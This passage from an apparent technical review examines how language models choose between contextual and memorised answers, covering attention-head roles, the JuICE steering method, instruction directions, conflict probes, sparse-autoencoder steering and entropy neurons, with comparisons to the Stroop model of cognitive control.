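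Much of this pattern could appear even if every component kept a fixed role. The memorised answer starts out probable on clean prompts, so almost any damage to the model lowers its probability. On paragraph conflicts, that probability averaged only 0.03, so it had little room to fall. An attention module also combines several heads, and different heads may contribute most to its output on different prompts.

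The results for single heads are more informative. Li and colleagues found the four heads whose removal most increased the contextual answer's probability on one-sentence conflicts, then removed the same heads on paragraph conflicts. The table gives the average change in each answer's probability. Each label gives the layer number, then the head number.

| Head removed | Contextual answer, one sentence | Contextual answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, paragraph |
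|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| (15, 6) | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (9, 3) | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| (13, 5) | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

On one-sentence conflicts, removing any of these heads helps the contextual answer, so all four act as memory heads. On paragraph conflicts, (8, 0) and (15, 6) keep that role, but (9, 3) and (13, 5) act as context heads. (The preprint calls the four "context heads" on one-sentence conflicts. The published version calls them memory heads, which fits the numbers.)

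The term "memory head" is imprecise even before the reversal. Removing (8, 0) raises the probability of the contextual answer by 0.18 but lowers that of the memorised answer by only 0.03, so the other 0.15 comes from the rest of the vocabulary. (9, 3) is the only head for which the memorised answer supplies more than half of the gain. The other three may mainly suppress the contextual answer, like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small.

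Li and colleagues next removed several heads together. They used a small part of the capitals data to rank heads by how much removing each one raised the memorised answer's probability on paragraph conflicts. They then tested combinations on the rest of the data. Removing the top head raised the average probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

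The researchers attribute the drop to interaction between heads. Removing an early head changes the residual stream that later heads receive, so a later head that used to promote "London" may promote "Warsaw" instead, and removing it becomes harmful. Alternatively, the lower-ranked heads may have looked useful only by chance on the small ranking sample. A further experiment makes this less likely, because combining individually helpful heads worked consistently once the researchers changed how they intervened.

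Li and colleagues call their overall finding a "superposition" of contextual information and parametric memory, their term for what the weights store. They mean that a component's role depends on the input it receives.

### Running the model twice

The changed method, *JuICE* (Just Run Twice), can push a model towards either answer without retraining. It first selects heads using only four example facts, each presented in all three kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues scaled each head's output up or down and added up the changes in the desired answer's probability. They discarded any head that made this answer less probable on any kind of prompt, which excludes heads like (9, 3). They kept the best 5 remaining heads in the smaller models and the best 10 in the larger ones, with one set to strengthen and another to weaken.

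The model then processes the prompt twice. The first run is normal, except that JuICE saves the selected heads' outputs. In the second run it adds a multiple of the saved output to each selected head:

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run.

The multiplier β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "London" in a normal run, but adds 2 to the logit for "Warsaw" once other heads have changed. Zeroing the head during a single run would remove the 2 from Warsaw's logit. JuICE with β = −1 instead subtracts the output saved from the normal run, which lowers London's logit by 3 and leaves the 2 added to Warsaw's in place.

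Li and colleagues compared JuICE with PH3, Jin and colleagues' method of pruning heads chosen by path patching. They also tested JuNE (Just Run Once), which selects heads as JuICE does but scales their outputs in a single run. PH3 had 200 examples for choosing heads. The table shows the percentage of memorised answers, averaged over the six domains. Each cell lists the result for one-sentence conflicts, then the result for paragraph conflicts.

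| Model | No intervention | PH3 | JuNE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 11.3 / 0.2 | 41.1 / 42.4 | 59.4 / 52.7 | 75.3 / 73.4 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 / 0.2 | 82.0 / 54.5 | 74.4 / 71.1 | 82.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11.0 / 0.4 | 78.1 / 39.2 | 77.4 / 73.7 | 84.2 / 84.7 |
| OLMo (7B) | 29.0 / 1.8 | 78.4 / 62.3 | 73.0 / 63.4 | 77.5 / 66.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 31.8 / 0.0 | 34.3 / 0.0 | 44.7 / 43.7 | 53.4 / 50.2 |
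| StableLM 2 (1.6B) | 14.1 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 43.2 | 67.8 / 51.6 | 71.8 / 63.5 |

On one-sentence conflicts, PH3 nearly matched JuICE in Llama 2 and slightly outperformed it in OLMo. Assuming that heads have fixed roles therefore does little harm to performance in these two models as long as the prompts are of one kind. On paragraph conflicts, JuICE outperformed PH3 in all six models, by 28.5 percentage points in Llama 2 but only 4.2 in OLMo.

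JuNE, which leaves out JuICE's second run, averaged about 19 points more than PH3 on paragraph conflicts, and the second run added another 11. On one-sentence conflicts, the corresponding gains were 3 and 8 points. JuNE's gain on paragraph conflicts may come from choosing heads that work on every kind of prompt, but JuNE also scales heads, while PH3 only removes them.

The comparison may also put PH3 at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues list 1 to 15 as the numbers of pruned heads they tried. If these are counts and not percentages, PH3 could prune at most 1.5% of Llama 2's 1,024 heads, whereas Jin and colleagues usually got their best results by pruning about 5%.

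Both methods selected their heads using only facts about capitals. Li and colleagues concluded that PH3's heads transfer only to closely related facts, such as official languages, and not to company headquarters. The Gemma-2b results fit this conclusion. On one-sentence conflicts about headquarters, PH3 raised the share of memorised answers to only 22.4%, compared with 60.0% for JuICE. But in Llama 2, PH3 reached 74.0% on the same kind of conflict and JuICE reached 74.3%. PH3 failed in Llama 2 only when the conflict was presented in a paragraph, where it reached 12.1% compared with 73.6% for JuICE, so the kind of prompt was a greater obstacle in that model than the subject matter.

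JuICE left accuracy on clean prompts almost unchanged in four models, but raised it from 78.7% to 84.5% in Llama 3 and from 59.8% to 69.6% in StableLM 2, mostly by improving answers about books' authors. Since the method adds no facts, these two models must have stored many authors' names that they did not normally output.

To make models follow the prompt instead, JuICE used heads chosen on altered proverbs, such as a prompt that asks the model to end "Better late than" with "early". Averaged over five test sets, JuICE did better than PH3 in all six models. One of these sets, NQ-Swap, contains questions about passages with substituted answers. JuICE did worse on it in OLMo, Phi-2 and StableLM 2 than a method that leaves the heads unchanged and amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the passage. In StableLM 2, JuICE scored 13.0% and the other method scored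 37.0%.

*Where Knowledge Collides* later applied JuICE to conflicts between two memorised facts. The heads that contributed most were mainly in the last layers, although some in Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B were in the first layer. The paper treats these early heads with caution because the logit lens is less reliable there.

### A head that learns recall and copying

To explain how one head could serve both answers, Li and colleagues built a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. It has two tasks, and in both the input ends with the same trigger token. If the trigger is "capital", the tasks look like this:

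- Recall: the input is "… Poland … capital" and the correct next token is "Warsaw".
- Copying: the input is "… capital London … capital" and the correct next token is "London".

The dots stand for filler tokens. A conflict prompt combines the two, as in "… capital London … Poland … capital".

The first layer performs the first step of an induction head, so the position of "London" also records that "capital" came before. In the second layer, the head at the final "capital" scores every position. A position that follows "capital" gets a score of C1, a position with a country gets C2, and the others get about 0. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights. For an input of T tokens,

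weight on "London" = exp(C1) / Z,

weight on "Poland" = exp(C2) / Z,

where Z = exp(C1) + exp(C2) + T − 2.

The same head then turns what it has attended to into logits. It maps "London" to itself with strength C3, and "Poland" to "Warsaw" with strength C4. The logits are therefore

London = C3 · exp(C1) / Z,

Warsaw = C4 · exp(C2) / Z.

Since Z is the same in both, recall wins when exp(C1)C3 < exp(C2)C4, or equivalently when C1 + ln C3 < C2 + ln C4. Recall can win because the head attends more to the country or because the link from the country to its capital is stronger.

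For an input of 20 tokens with C1 = 4, C2 = 3 and C3 = C4 = 10, exp(4) is 54.6, exp(3) is 20.1 and Z is 92.7. The head gives 59% of its attention to "London" and 22% to "Poland". Copying wins because London's logit is 5.89 and Warsaw's is 2.17. With the same attention, recall would win only if C4 exceeded 27.2. At C4 = 30, Warsaw's logit is 6.50.

The two sources also compete for attention inside the head. If the first layer did not mark "London" as following "capital", its score would be 0 and "Poland" would receive 51% of the attention instead of 22%. With C4 = 10, Warsaw's logit would then be 5.14. The cue for copying therefore more than halves the contribution of recall before the logits are compared. In the 1990 Stroop model, by contrast, a conflicting word leaves the colour pathway's activity unchanged and affects only the response units.

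The second head also changes roles in this example. In the intact model, removing it would lower the logit for London more than the logit for Warsaw, so it counts as a context head. Removing the first head prevents the second from finding "London", which turns the second into a memory head and leaves logits of 5.14 for Warsaw and 0.26 for London.

PH3 or JuNE would remove both heads if it classed both as context heads, and the model could then only guess. JuICE also removes the first head's contribution, but it subtracts the second head's saved output from that head's new output. This gives Warsaw 5.14 − 2.17 = 2.97 and London 0.26 − 5.89 = −5.63, so the model answers "Warsaw". The contrast is extreme because this model has only two heads, so removing both leaves it with no information about the prompt. In a real model, other heads would remain after PH3 had pruned a few.

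### What the training result assumes

Li and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can produce the second head's two functions. The proof relies on several simplifications:

- The first layer already works perfectly, and only the second layer learns.
- The second layer uses linear attention, without softmax, and ignores the order of the tokens.
- The vectors for different tokens are exactly orthogonal, so no token resembles another.
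- Each fact and each copied answer appears once in the training data, and copied answers are never the answers to facts.
- The learned weights start at zero and reach their final form in two large steps. The result holds on average over the random training data.

The condition for recall to win uses softmax attention, so the training result does not directly establish its values of C1 to C4. Li and colleagues suggest that these values would depend on how often a fact appears in training, which would agree with Yu and colleagues' findings on frequent countries. But every fact in the proof is equally frequent, so it does not derive the frequency effect.

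A larger gap is that the second layer of Li and colleagues' model has only one head. They conclude that standard training encourages recall and copying to share a head, but in this model the two functions must share one if the layer is to learn both. A real layer has several heads, so training could assign each function to a different one. The proof shows that one head can perform both functions and that training can produce such a head, but it does not show that training prefers sharing when separate heads are available.

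### Changed roles or indirect effects

Even if training tends to produce shared heads, the reversal of (9, 3) and (13, 5) may have another cause. When researchers remove a head and let the rest of the model respond, they measure what *Successor Heads* (2023) calls the head's *total effect*, which combines its direct effect on the logits with its indirect effect through later components. Li and colleagues measured total effects, and at least 12 layers follow each of these heads, so indirect effects may have caused the reversal.

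Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit for "Warsaw" on both one-sentence and paragraph conflicts. On a one-sentence conflict, removing the head lowers that logit by 1. On a paragraph conflict, removing it might cause a later head to add 2, for a net rise of 1. The first head would then look like a context head on the paragraph, although its own output was the same in both cases.

Later components often respond when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studied a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, found that removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found that, for many of the later heads, the model partly compensated when that head was removed. Without compensation, the correct token's logit would have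 changed by the removed head's direct effect.

This kind of compensation was incomplete in both studies, so it would not usually turn a loss into a gain, which the example requires. The effect could also reverse if head (9, 3) supplied information that later copying heads used only on paragraph conflicts. Removing that head would then weaken the contextual answer even if its direct contribution always favoured the memorised one.

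Suppression heads add another indirect route. When McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small, the direct effects of all later heads changed. Two suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the compensation because they had less copying to suppress. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such heads already oppose other heads in the intact model, rather than starting to repair the model after a removal. On the same task, all seven heads that followed its proposed rule acted as counterweights. Removing a copying head on a conflict prompt may therefore also weaken the suppression of "London", so the total effect would combine the loss of copying with the weaker suppression.

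*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) criticised Jin and colleagues for examining each head in isolation and ignoring interactions between heads. The criticism also applies to Li and colleagues' table of four heads, but not to their tests of several heads together, which are better evidence that heads' roles depend on input. Outputs saved from a normal run steered the model more reliably than outputs from the altered run, which suggests that the heads' outputs had changed. Li and colleagues describe the second run as a way to avoid indirect effects. But a head whose output changes when other heads are altered does not necessarily carry both answers.

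Head attribution could help decide between these explanations. If the direct contribution of head (9, 3) favoured Warsaw on one-sentence conflicts and London on paragraph conflicts, the reversal would come from the head itself. If it favoured Warsaw on both, the reversal would come from later components. Li and colleagues reported only the effects of removal.

A head that draws on both "Poland" and "London" would be inconsistent with the 1990 network even if it never reversed roles, because each intermediate unit in that network receives either colour or word input. Cohen and colleagues' wider framework is harder to contradict because it allows pathways to intersect before the response. But it suggests that two answers should interfere more when they depend on the same heads. Li and colleagues did not compare prompts by how much their two answers depended on the same heads.

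## Internal signals that select context or memory

Li and colleagues found heads whose role changed with the kind of prompt. An instruction about which source to use could affect the outcome more directly. In the Stroop model, task demand units provide this guidance without carrying an answer. Most of the conflict prompts described so far lack an equivalent because they do not indicate which answer the user wants. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added an explicit instruction and looked for the signal it produces inside three language models.

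### Prompts that name the source

Each prompt consists of a context, an instruction and a question. A version of the Poland prompt would state that the capital of Poland is London, add either "Only consider the context in answering the query" or "Ignore the context in answering the query", and then ask for the capital. The correct answer is London with the first instruction and Warsaw with the second. The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so any difference in the model's internal activity must come from it.

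Minder and colleagues scored models by *pair accuracy*, which counts a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answers both correctly. For N pairs,

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ c_i · m_i,

where c_i is 1 if the model gives the contextual answer when told to use the context, and m_i is 1 if it gives the memorised answer when told to ignore the context. Otherwise they are 0. A model that always repeats the context gets half of the individual prompts right but has a pair accuracy of 0%.

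The main dataset, BaseFakepedia, covers 23 kinds of facts. Each context is a paragraph that a language model wrote to support a false answer, such as that Pasi Rautiainen, a Finn, is a citizen of Tunisia. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral-v0.3 (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (9 billion) on this task, changing only the attention weights. The tuned models reached pair accuracies of 85% to 95%. Llama-3.1 also reached about 88% without fine-tuning when the prompt included ten solved examples.

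This ability transferred only partly. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1 did slightly worse on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and much worse on arithmetic problems whose context changed the value of a number. One of these problems states that 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the contextual answer is 5 and the memorised answer is 3. A model tuned on the written instructions also struggled when the prompt instead gave a "context weight" of 0 or 1.

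### The layers that carry the instruction

To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues patched attention outputs at the last token, using outputs saved from a run on another prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so testing every combination of layers would take more than four billion runs. Their search needs only a number of runs proportional to the number of layers:

1. Patch a range of layers that starts at the bottom of the network, and extend it upwards until the answer from the saved run becomes highly probable at some layer.
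2. Drop layers from the bottom of the range for as long as that answer stays highly probable.
3. If the answer still loses at the output, find later layers where its probability changes sharply, and patch those too.

They used a *patchscope* to measure an answer's probability partway through the network. A patchscope uses the model itself to translate an intermediate vector into words, and they considered it more reliable than the logit lens.

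The search used three kinds of prompt pairs. Pairs that differ only in the instruction locate the layers that carry the instruction. When the instruction is to answer from memory, changing the country in the question locates the layers that supply the memorised answer. When the instruction is to answer from the context, changing the false city given there locates the layers that supply the contextual answer.

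In the fine-tuned Llama-3.1, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the effect of the instruction in both directions. When the patch switched the model to the contextual answer, that answer remained improbable until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues therefore concluded that layers 12 to 16 carry the instruction and that later layers use it to retrieve the answer.

The contextual answer comes mainly from layer 24 onwards, while much of the memorised answer comes from layers 13 to 18. Layer 24 is necessary for both, since the researchers could not successfully change either answer without patching it. They suggest that this layer retrieves one answer or the other depending on the instruction.

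MLPs at the last token seem to matter less than attention. When the researchers patched the outputs of all these MLPs, the memorised answer from the saved run reached a probability of at most 54%. Patching attention in seven layers raised it to 86%. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' results for the last token.

### One direction in layer 16

The residual stream after layer 16 is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the instruction might affect any combination of them. Minder and colleagues tested whether a single direction was enough. They represented this direction by a unit vector **u**. The dot product **u** · **h** measures how much of a residual stream vector **h** lies in this direction.

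To find **u**, the researchers ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction. They replaced the component along **u** in one prompt's activation with the component from the other, left everything perpendicular to **u** unchanged, and let the model produce its answer. They kept the model fixed and trained **u** to make the answer switch as reliably as possible.

They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the number by hand:

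new **h** = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + c**u**,

with c = 6 to select the context and c = −6 to select memory. If the original number were 2, for example, selecting memory would move the vector by −8 along **u** and change nothing else. The same two settings served for every question, so the signal cannot contain "London" or "Warsaw". In this respect it resembles a task demand unit.

With this intervention and no instruction, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it received the instruction in words. The researchers then used the same direction in related models without learning a new one:

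- The ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had no training on this task, reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions.
- The base model, which has no instruction tuning, scored 0% without examples. With ten solved examples, it did better than both its own unsteered baseline and the steered fine-tuned model.
- The intervention worked relatively poorly in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues suspect that its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

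The transfer matters because training can find a direction that changes the output but that the model does not normally use. If fine-tuning had created the direction, it should not have worked so well in a model without that fine-tuning. However, the 0% result shows that a source signal does not help a model that cannot otherwise do the task.

The numbers that models produce on their own when given written instructions provide further evidence. Among versions of Llama-3.1, those with a larger gap between the average numbers for the two instructions tended to have higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. Mistral and Gemma have comparable directions, with correlations above 0.87. These correlations suggest that capable models set the number themselves, but do not prove that doing so causes the higher accuracy.

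The best settings were 5 for memory and −5 for context in Mistral, and −100 for memory and 150 for context in Gemma. The sign is arbitrary, since **u** could just as well point the other way.

A single number puts context and memory at opposite ends of one scale. The Stroop model has a separate task demand unit for each pathway, so it can represent attention to both or to neither. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) used a separate direction for each source to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it explained its answers. These directions were almost exactly perpendicular, and prompts with the most context strongly activated both. One scale may therefore be enough when a prompt requires a choice between sources, but not when the model can combine them.

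### Opening a pathway or choosing an answer

The signal in layer 16 could act before the two answers compete, as a task demand unit does, by determining what information later attention heads use. Alternatively, both answers could already be present at the last token, and the signal could determine which one later layers strengthen.

Attention gives the signal a simple way to open a pathway, because a shift along **u** can change how well a head's query matches different words. Suppose a head in layer 24 would otherwise score "London" and "Poland" equally, and the signal for context adds 1 to London's score and subtracts 1 from Poland's. If the head attended only to these two words, London would receive 88% of its attention and Poland 12%. The signal for memory would reverse these figures. In either case, the head would still take some content from the unwanted source, much as the ignored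 word still has some influence in the Stroop model.

The contextual answer fits this account, because it becomes probable only after the signal is in place. The memorised answer is harder to interpret, because some of it arrives in layers 13 to 18, which overlap with the layers that carry the instruction. By layer 16, the last token may already contain part of "Warsaw", and a signal to use the context would then have to let "London" outweigh it. Minder and colleagues patched the attention output of whole layers, so their results do not show whether individual heads changed what they attended to.

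Both mechanisms may therefore operate in the same model. An experiment could distinguish them by setting the number in layer 16 and recording where the heads in layer 24 attend. If their attention moved between "London" and "Poland", the signal would be opening one route and narrowing the other. If their attention stayed the same and only their effect on the logits changed, the signal would be acting on information the heads had already retrieved.

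Pair accuracy also cannot measure how much an ignored source still influences the model. A model that ranks "Warsaw" far above "London" gets the same score as one that ranks it only slightly higher. Comparing the logits with and without the false statement, while holding the signal fixed, would measure this influence.

### Conflict as a source of control

In the 1990 simulations, the experimenter switched on the task demand unit. A language model has to derive the equivalent signal from the prompt, and in Llama-3.1 the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 apparently carry it to the last token. This explains how a written instruction can affect the answer, but many conflict prompts contain no instruction. The model must then select context or memory based on other cues, such as the wording, the position of the false statement or the strength of the stored fact.

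The Stroop model had a similar problem, because it did not explain how people know when they need more attention. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the brain monitors for conflict, meaning incompatible responses that are active together, and strengthens control when it detects any. The paper linked this monitoring to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe that is more active when people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

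They tested the idea on a 1994 version of the Stroop model in which response units inhibit one another. This version also has connections from the stimulus back to the task demand units, so a printed word can help activate the unit for reading. Botvinick and colleagues added one unit that measures conflict among the responses as

E = −Σ a_i · a_j · w_ij,

where a_i and a_j are the activations of two response units, w_ij is the weight between them, and the sum includes each pair once. The weight is negative because the units inhibit each other, so E is positive when both are active. In Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a software version of the model, the weight is −2. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 then give a conflict of 0.50, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. If either unit is inactive, the conflict is 0.

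*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* points out that the formula also gives 0.18 for activations of 0.3 and 0.3, although two equally active responses should conflict more than a strong one and a weak one. The measure is therefore reliable only in networks where total activation stays roughly constant.

In the simulation, conflicting words produced more conflict than matching or neutral ones, as the theory requires. Weakening the input from the colour-naming unit increased the conflict further. Botvinick and colleagues then used the conflict on each trial to adjust the strength of control on the next:

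C(t + 1) = λ · C(t) + (1 − λ) · (α · E(t) + β).

Here C is the strength of control, t is the trial number, E(t) is the total conflict during that trial, and α and β are scaling constants. The constant λ determines how slowly control changes. For the Stroop task it was 0.95, so the effect of any one trial halves after about 14 more trials. With this feedback, the model reproduced the finding that conflicting words slow people less when such words are frequent, because each conflict strengthened colour naming a little and the effects accumulated.

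Later researchers disagreed about what counts as conflict. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* objects that more recent versions of the theory also count sensory noise and lapses of attention, which can outweigh any mismatch between word and colour. Under that definition, a conflict signal does not necessarily mean that two answers are competing.

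Botvinick and colleagues' formula does not apply directly to a transformer, because no weight connects the logits of "London" and "Warsaw". They also considered a measure based on entropy (how evenly probability is spread), but avoided it because it required converting activations into probabilities. It would be easier to apply to a transformer, which already does this conversion with the softmax function.

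The timing of the feedback also differs. A language model normally keeps no activations between separate prompts, so a conflict on a prompt about Poland could not increase control on a later prompt about France. A conflict signal would have to appear in one layer and influence later layers to affect the answer to the same prompt.

### Probing for conflict

Researchers have looked for such a signal with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the prompt from a model's activations. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with a short piece of evidence. The evidence supported the model's memorised answer in half of the prompts they compared and contradicted it in the other half. They trained a separate probe for each layer to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using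 the activations at the last token, before the model began its answer.

The probes performed at chance in the early layers. Their accuracy rose from around layer 8, peaked at about 90% in layer 14 and then declined slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same trend. After layer 14, probes on attention and MLP outputs did much worse than those on the residual stream, so later layers seem to add little new information about the conflict.

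But the two sets of prompts differ in more than conflict with memory. The false evidence came from NQ-Swap, whose substituted answers may fit their passages poorly, so a probe could learn to detect the poor fit rather than the conflict. The models also usually give different kinds of answers in the two conditions, so a probe might detect that the upcoming answer differs from the memorised one. Passages with substituted names about facts the model never learned would be a useful control, because they would have the same odd wording but no conflict with memory.

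Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on conflict prompts alone, to predict whether the model would give the contextual or the memorised answer. These probes improved until layer 16, two layers after the peak for detecting conflict. The researchers inferred that the model detects a conflict before it selects a source. This order fits conflict monitoring but does not show that detection leads to the selection. The two kinds of information could develop separately at different speeds, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

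From about layer 20 to layer 30, the residual stream also differed depending on the source of the answer. When the model used the context, a few entries of the vector were much larger than the rest. Since this pattern appeared after the layers in which the probes predicted the answer best, it may be a result of the decision rather than a cause.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

To find out whether signals in these middle layers affect the answer, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, changed them directly. Their method, SpARE, uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to describe a model's activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

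**h** ≈ z_1**f**_1 + z_2**f**_2 + … + z_n**f**_n + **b**.

Each **f** is a fixed vector called a *feature*, each z is that feature's strength in the current activation, and **b** is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given prompt. Each feature is meant to have a single meaning, which individual entries of **h** usually lack.

SpARE collects activations from conflict prompts, some of which the model answered from context and others from memory. It keeps the features whose strengths best predict which answer the model gave, and divides them into context features and memory features. To steer towards memory, it subtracts the context features and adds the memory features, but only as far as their average strengths in the collected examples.

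Suppose a context feature has an average strength of 3 and a memory feature has an average of 4. If their strengths on the current prompt are 2 and 1, SpARE subtracts 2 from the context feature and adds 3 to the memory feature, leaving them at 0 and 4. A multiplier can scale the whole change. The method changes activations only at the last token of the prompt, in four middle layers of the Llama models and six layers of Gemma2-9B.

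The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended source on two sets of conflict prompts. Each cell gives the result without steering and then with SpARE.

| Model and dataset | Steered to memory | Steered to context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, NQ-Swap | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama2-7B, NQ-Swap | 22.2 → 43.8 | 41.7 → 69.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, NQ-Swap | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |
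| Llama3-8B, Macnoise | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
| Llama2-7B, Macnoise | 22.4 → 35.4 | 62.4 → 87.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, Macnoise | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

Steering towards either source increased its use in every case, so activations in these layers influence the choice. But steering towards memory never raised the share of memorised answers to 50%. On NQ-Swap, solved examples in the prompt were almost as effective as SpARE in Llama3-8B, producing 43.7% memorised answers when used to favour memory and 73.4% contextual answers when used to favour context. On Macnoise, the examples lowered contextual answers from 69.4% to 51.8%, whereas SpARE raised them.

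Steering worked only when the researchers changed both groups of features. When they only added the features for the desired source, the models did worse than without steering. When they only removed the features for the unwanted source, the models gave neither the contextual nor the memorised answer. A task demand unit in the 1990 model works by excitation alone, and switching it off weakens a pathway without destroying the response. The features that SpARE removes therefore probably do more than indicate a source, and a transformer may need some of them to produce any answer.

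When the researchers steered Llama3-8B towards memory by editing layer 15, the probes became worse at detecting conflict, and when they steered it towards the context, the probes became better. This is hard to explain if the probes detect only the mismatch between the evidence and memory, which was the same each time. The probes may partly detect which answer the model is about to give, which would explain the change.

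The experiment leaves open whether detecting a conflict changes the outcome. SpARE selects features that predict the answer, so its success shows that those features affect the answer, but the conflict signal could be a result of them. A direct test would remove only the direction that the conflict probe uses and check whether the answer changed. If conflict worked as Botvinick and colleagues proposed, a stronger signal should also favour whichever source the instruction requires. In the steering experiment, the signal instead grew when the model relied on the context.

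The location of the effect is more consistent across studies. SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 in Llama3-8B, chosen for their performance on separate test questions. Minder and colleagues found that layers 12 to 16 carry the instruction in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The middle layers thus appear to contain information about which source to use, even when the prompt gives no instruction.

### Entropy neurons

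*Entropy neurons*, which are units in the last MLP, can also affect the competition. They change how confident a model is with little effect on the order of its predictions. Most of what such a neuron adds to the residual stream lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so it barely changes any logit directly. But it makes the residual vector larger, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits and the gaps between them.

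*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tests whether these neurons hold back copying from the prompt. Earlier work had suggested a link, because induction heads influence them. The prompts include "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete with "Italy", "France" or something else.

They identified entropy neurons by two measures. One is how unevenly a neuron's output affects the logits of different tokens, which should be low. The other is the share of its output that lies in the directions the unembedding matrix almost ignores:

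ρ = (length of the output within those directions) / (length of the whole output).

A neuron with ρ = 1 would have only the small direct effect on the logits that these directions allow. In Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers selected 12 neurons, less than 0.2% of those in the last MLP. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the dataset and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

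| Phi-1.5's original answer | Switched to contextual, entropy neurons | Switched to contextual, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The neurons do seem to restrain copying, since replies switched to the contextual answer more often than in the control. But most of the effect came from replies that had given neither answer, of which 6.2% became contextual in Llama-3-8B and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. Only about 4 in 1,000 memorised answers became contextual, compared with 2 in 1,000 for random neurons.

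The evidence is also stronger in some models than in others. In Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than about 99% of the random sets did. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, they exceeded only 91% and 92.5% of the random sets, so the result could more easily be due to chance.

This mechanism should produce small effects. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, and dividing all the logits by the same number cannot change which token that is. In Llama-3-8B, whose final normalisation has no learned shift, any switch between the two answers must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. Measuring the probabilities of both answers, as well as the final choice, would show how much the neurons reduce the model's confidence in a copied answer.

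Entropy neurons are a poor match for task demand units because they mainly narrow or widen the gap between answers that other components have already ranked. They also differ from copy-suppressing heads such as L10H7, which lower the logit of a particular copied token. The closest equivalent in the Stroop model would be a change that brought the activations of all the response units closer together. The model would then take longer to respond but would usually give the same answer.

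## Interference from a word's usual meaning after it is redefined

Psychologists measure how much an ignored word still influences people in the Stroop task by comparing conflicting words with a neutral stimulus, such as a row of Xs. *Priors Persist Through Suppression* (Wang, 2026) makes the same comparison in language models, using prompts that give familiar words new meanings.

In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must give a word related to "doctor" using only this glossary. The required, contextual answer is "forest". "Hospital", which Wang calls the *distractor*, stands in for the memorised answer, though it is a common association rather than a fact. In the neutral control, the glossary defines "class" as "forest" and the question is about "class". The two candidate answers stay the same, but "class" has no strong association with "hospital".

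### The interference score

For each prompt x, Wang calculated how strongly the model prefers the required answer:

S(x) = log P(required answer) − log P(distractor).

If each answer is a single token, this margin equals the difference between their logits. The interference score is the margin lost to the conflict:

interference = average S(neutral prompts) − S(conflict prompt).

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin was 16.78 when the glossary defined "class" and 8.03 when it defined "doctor", a drop of 8.75. "Forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the first case and about 3,000 times as probable in the second. The required answer was far more probable than the distractor both times, so a test that recorded only which was more probable would show no interference. Wang averaged over six neutral words for each item, giving this one a final score of 8.61.

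The margin could be smaller because "doctor" makes "hospital" more probable, or because the model gives "forest" a lower probability as a meaning of "doctor" than as a meaning of "class". The score alone can't be used to tell which answer changed.

### Results in 11 models

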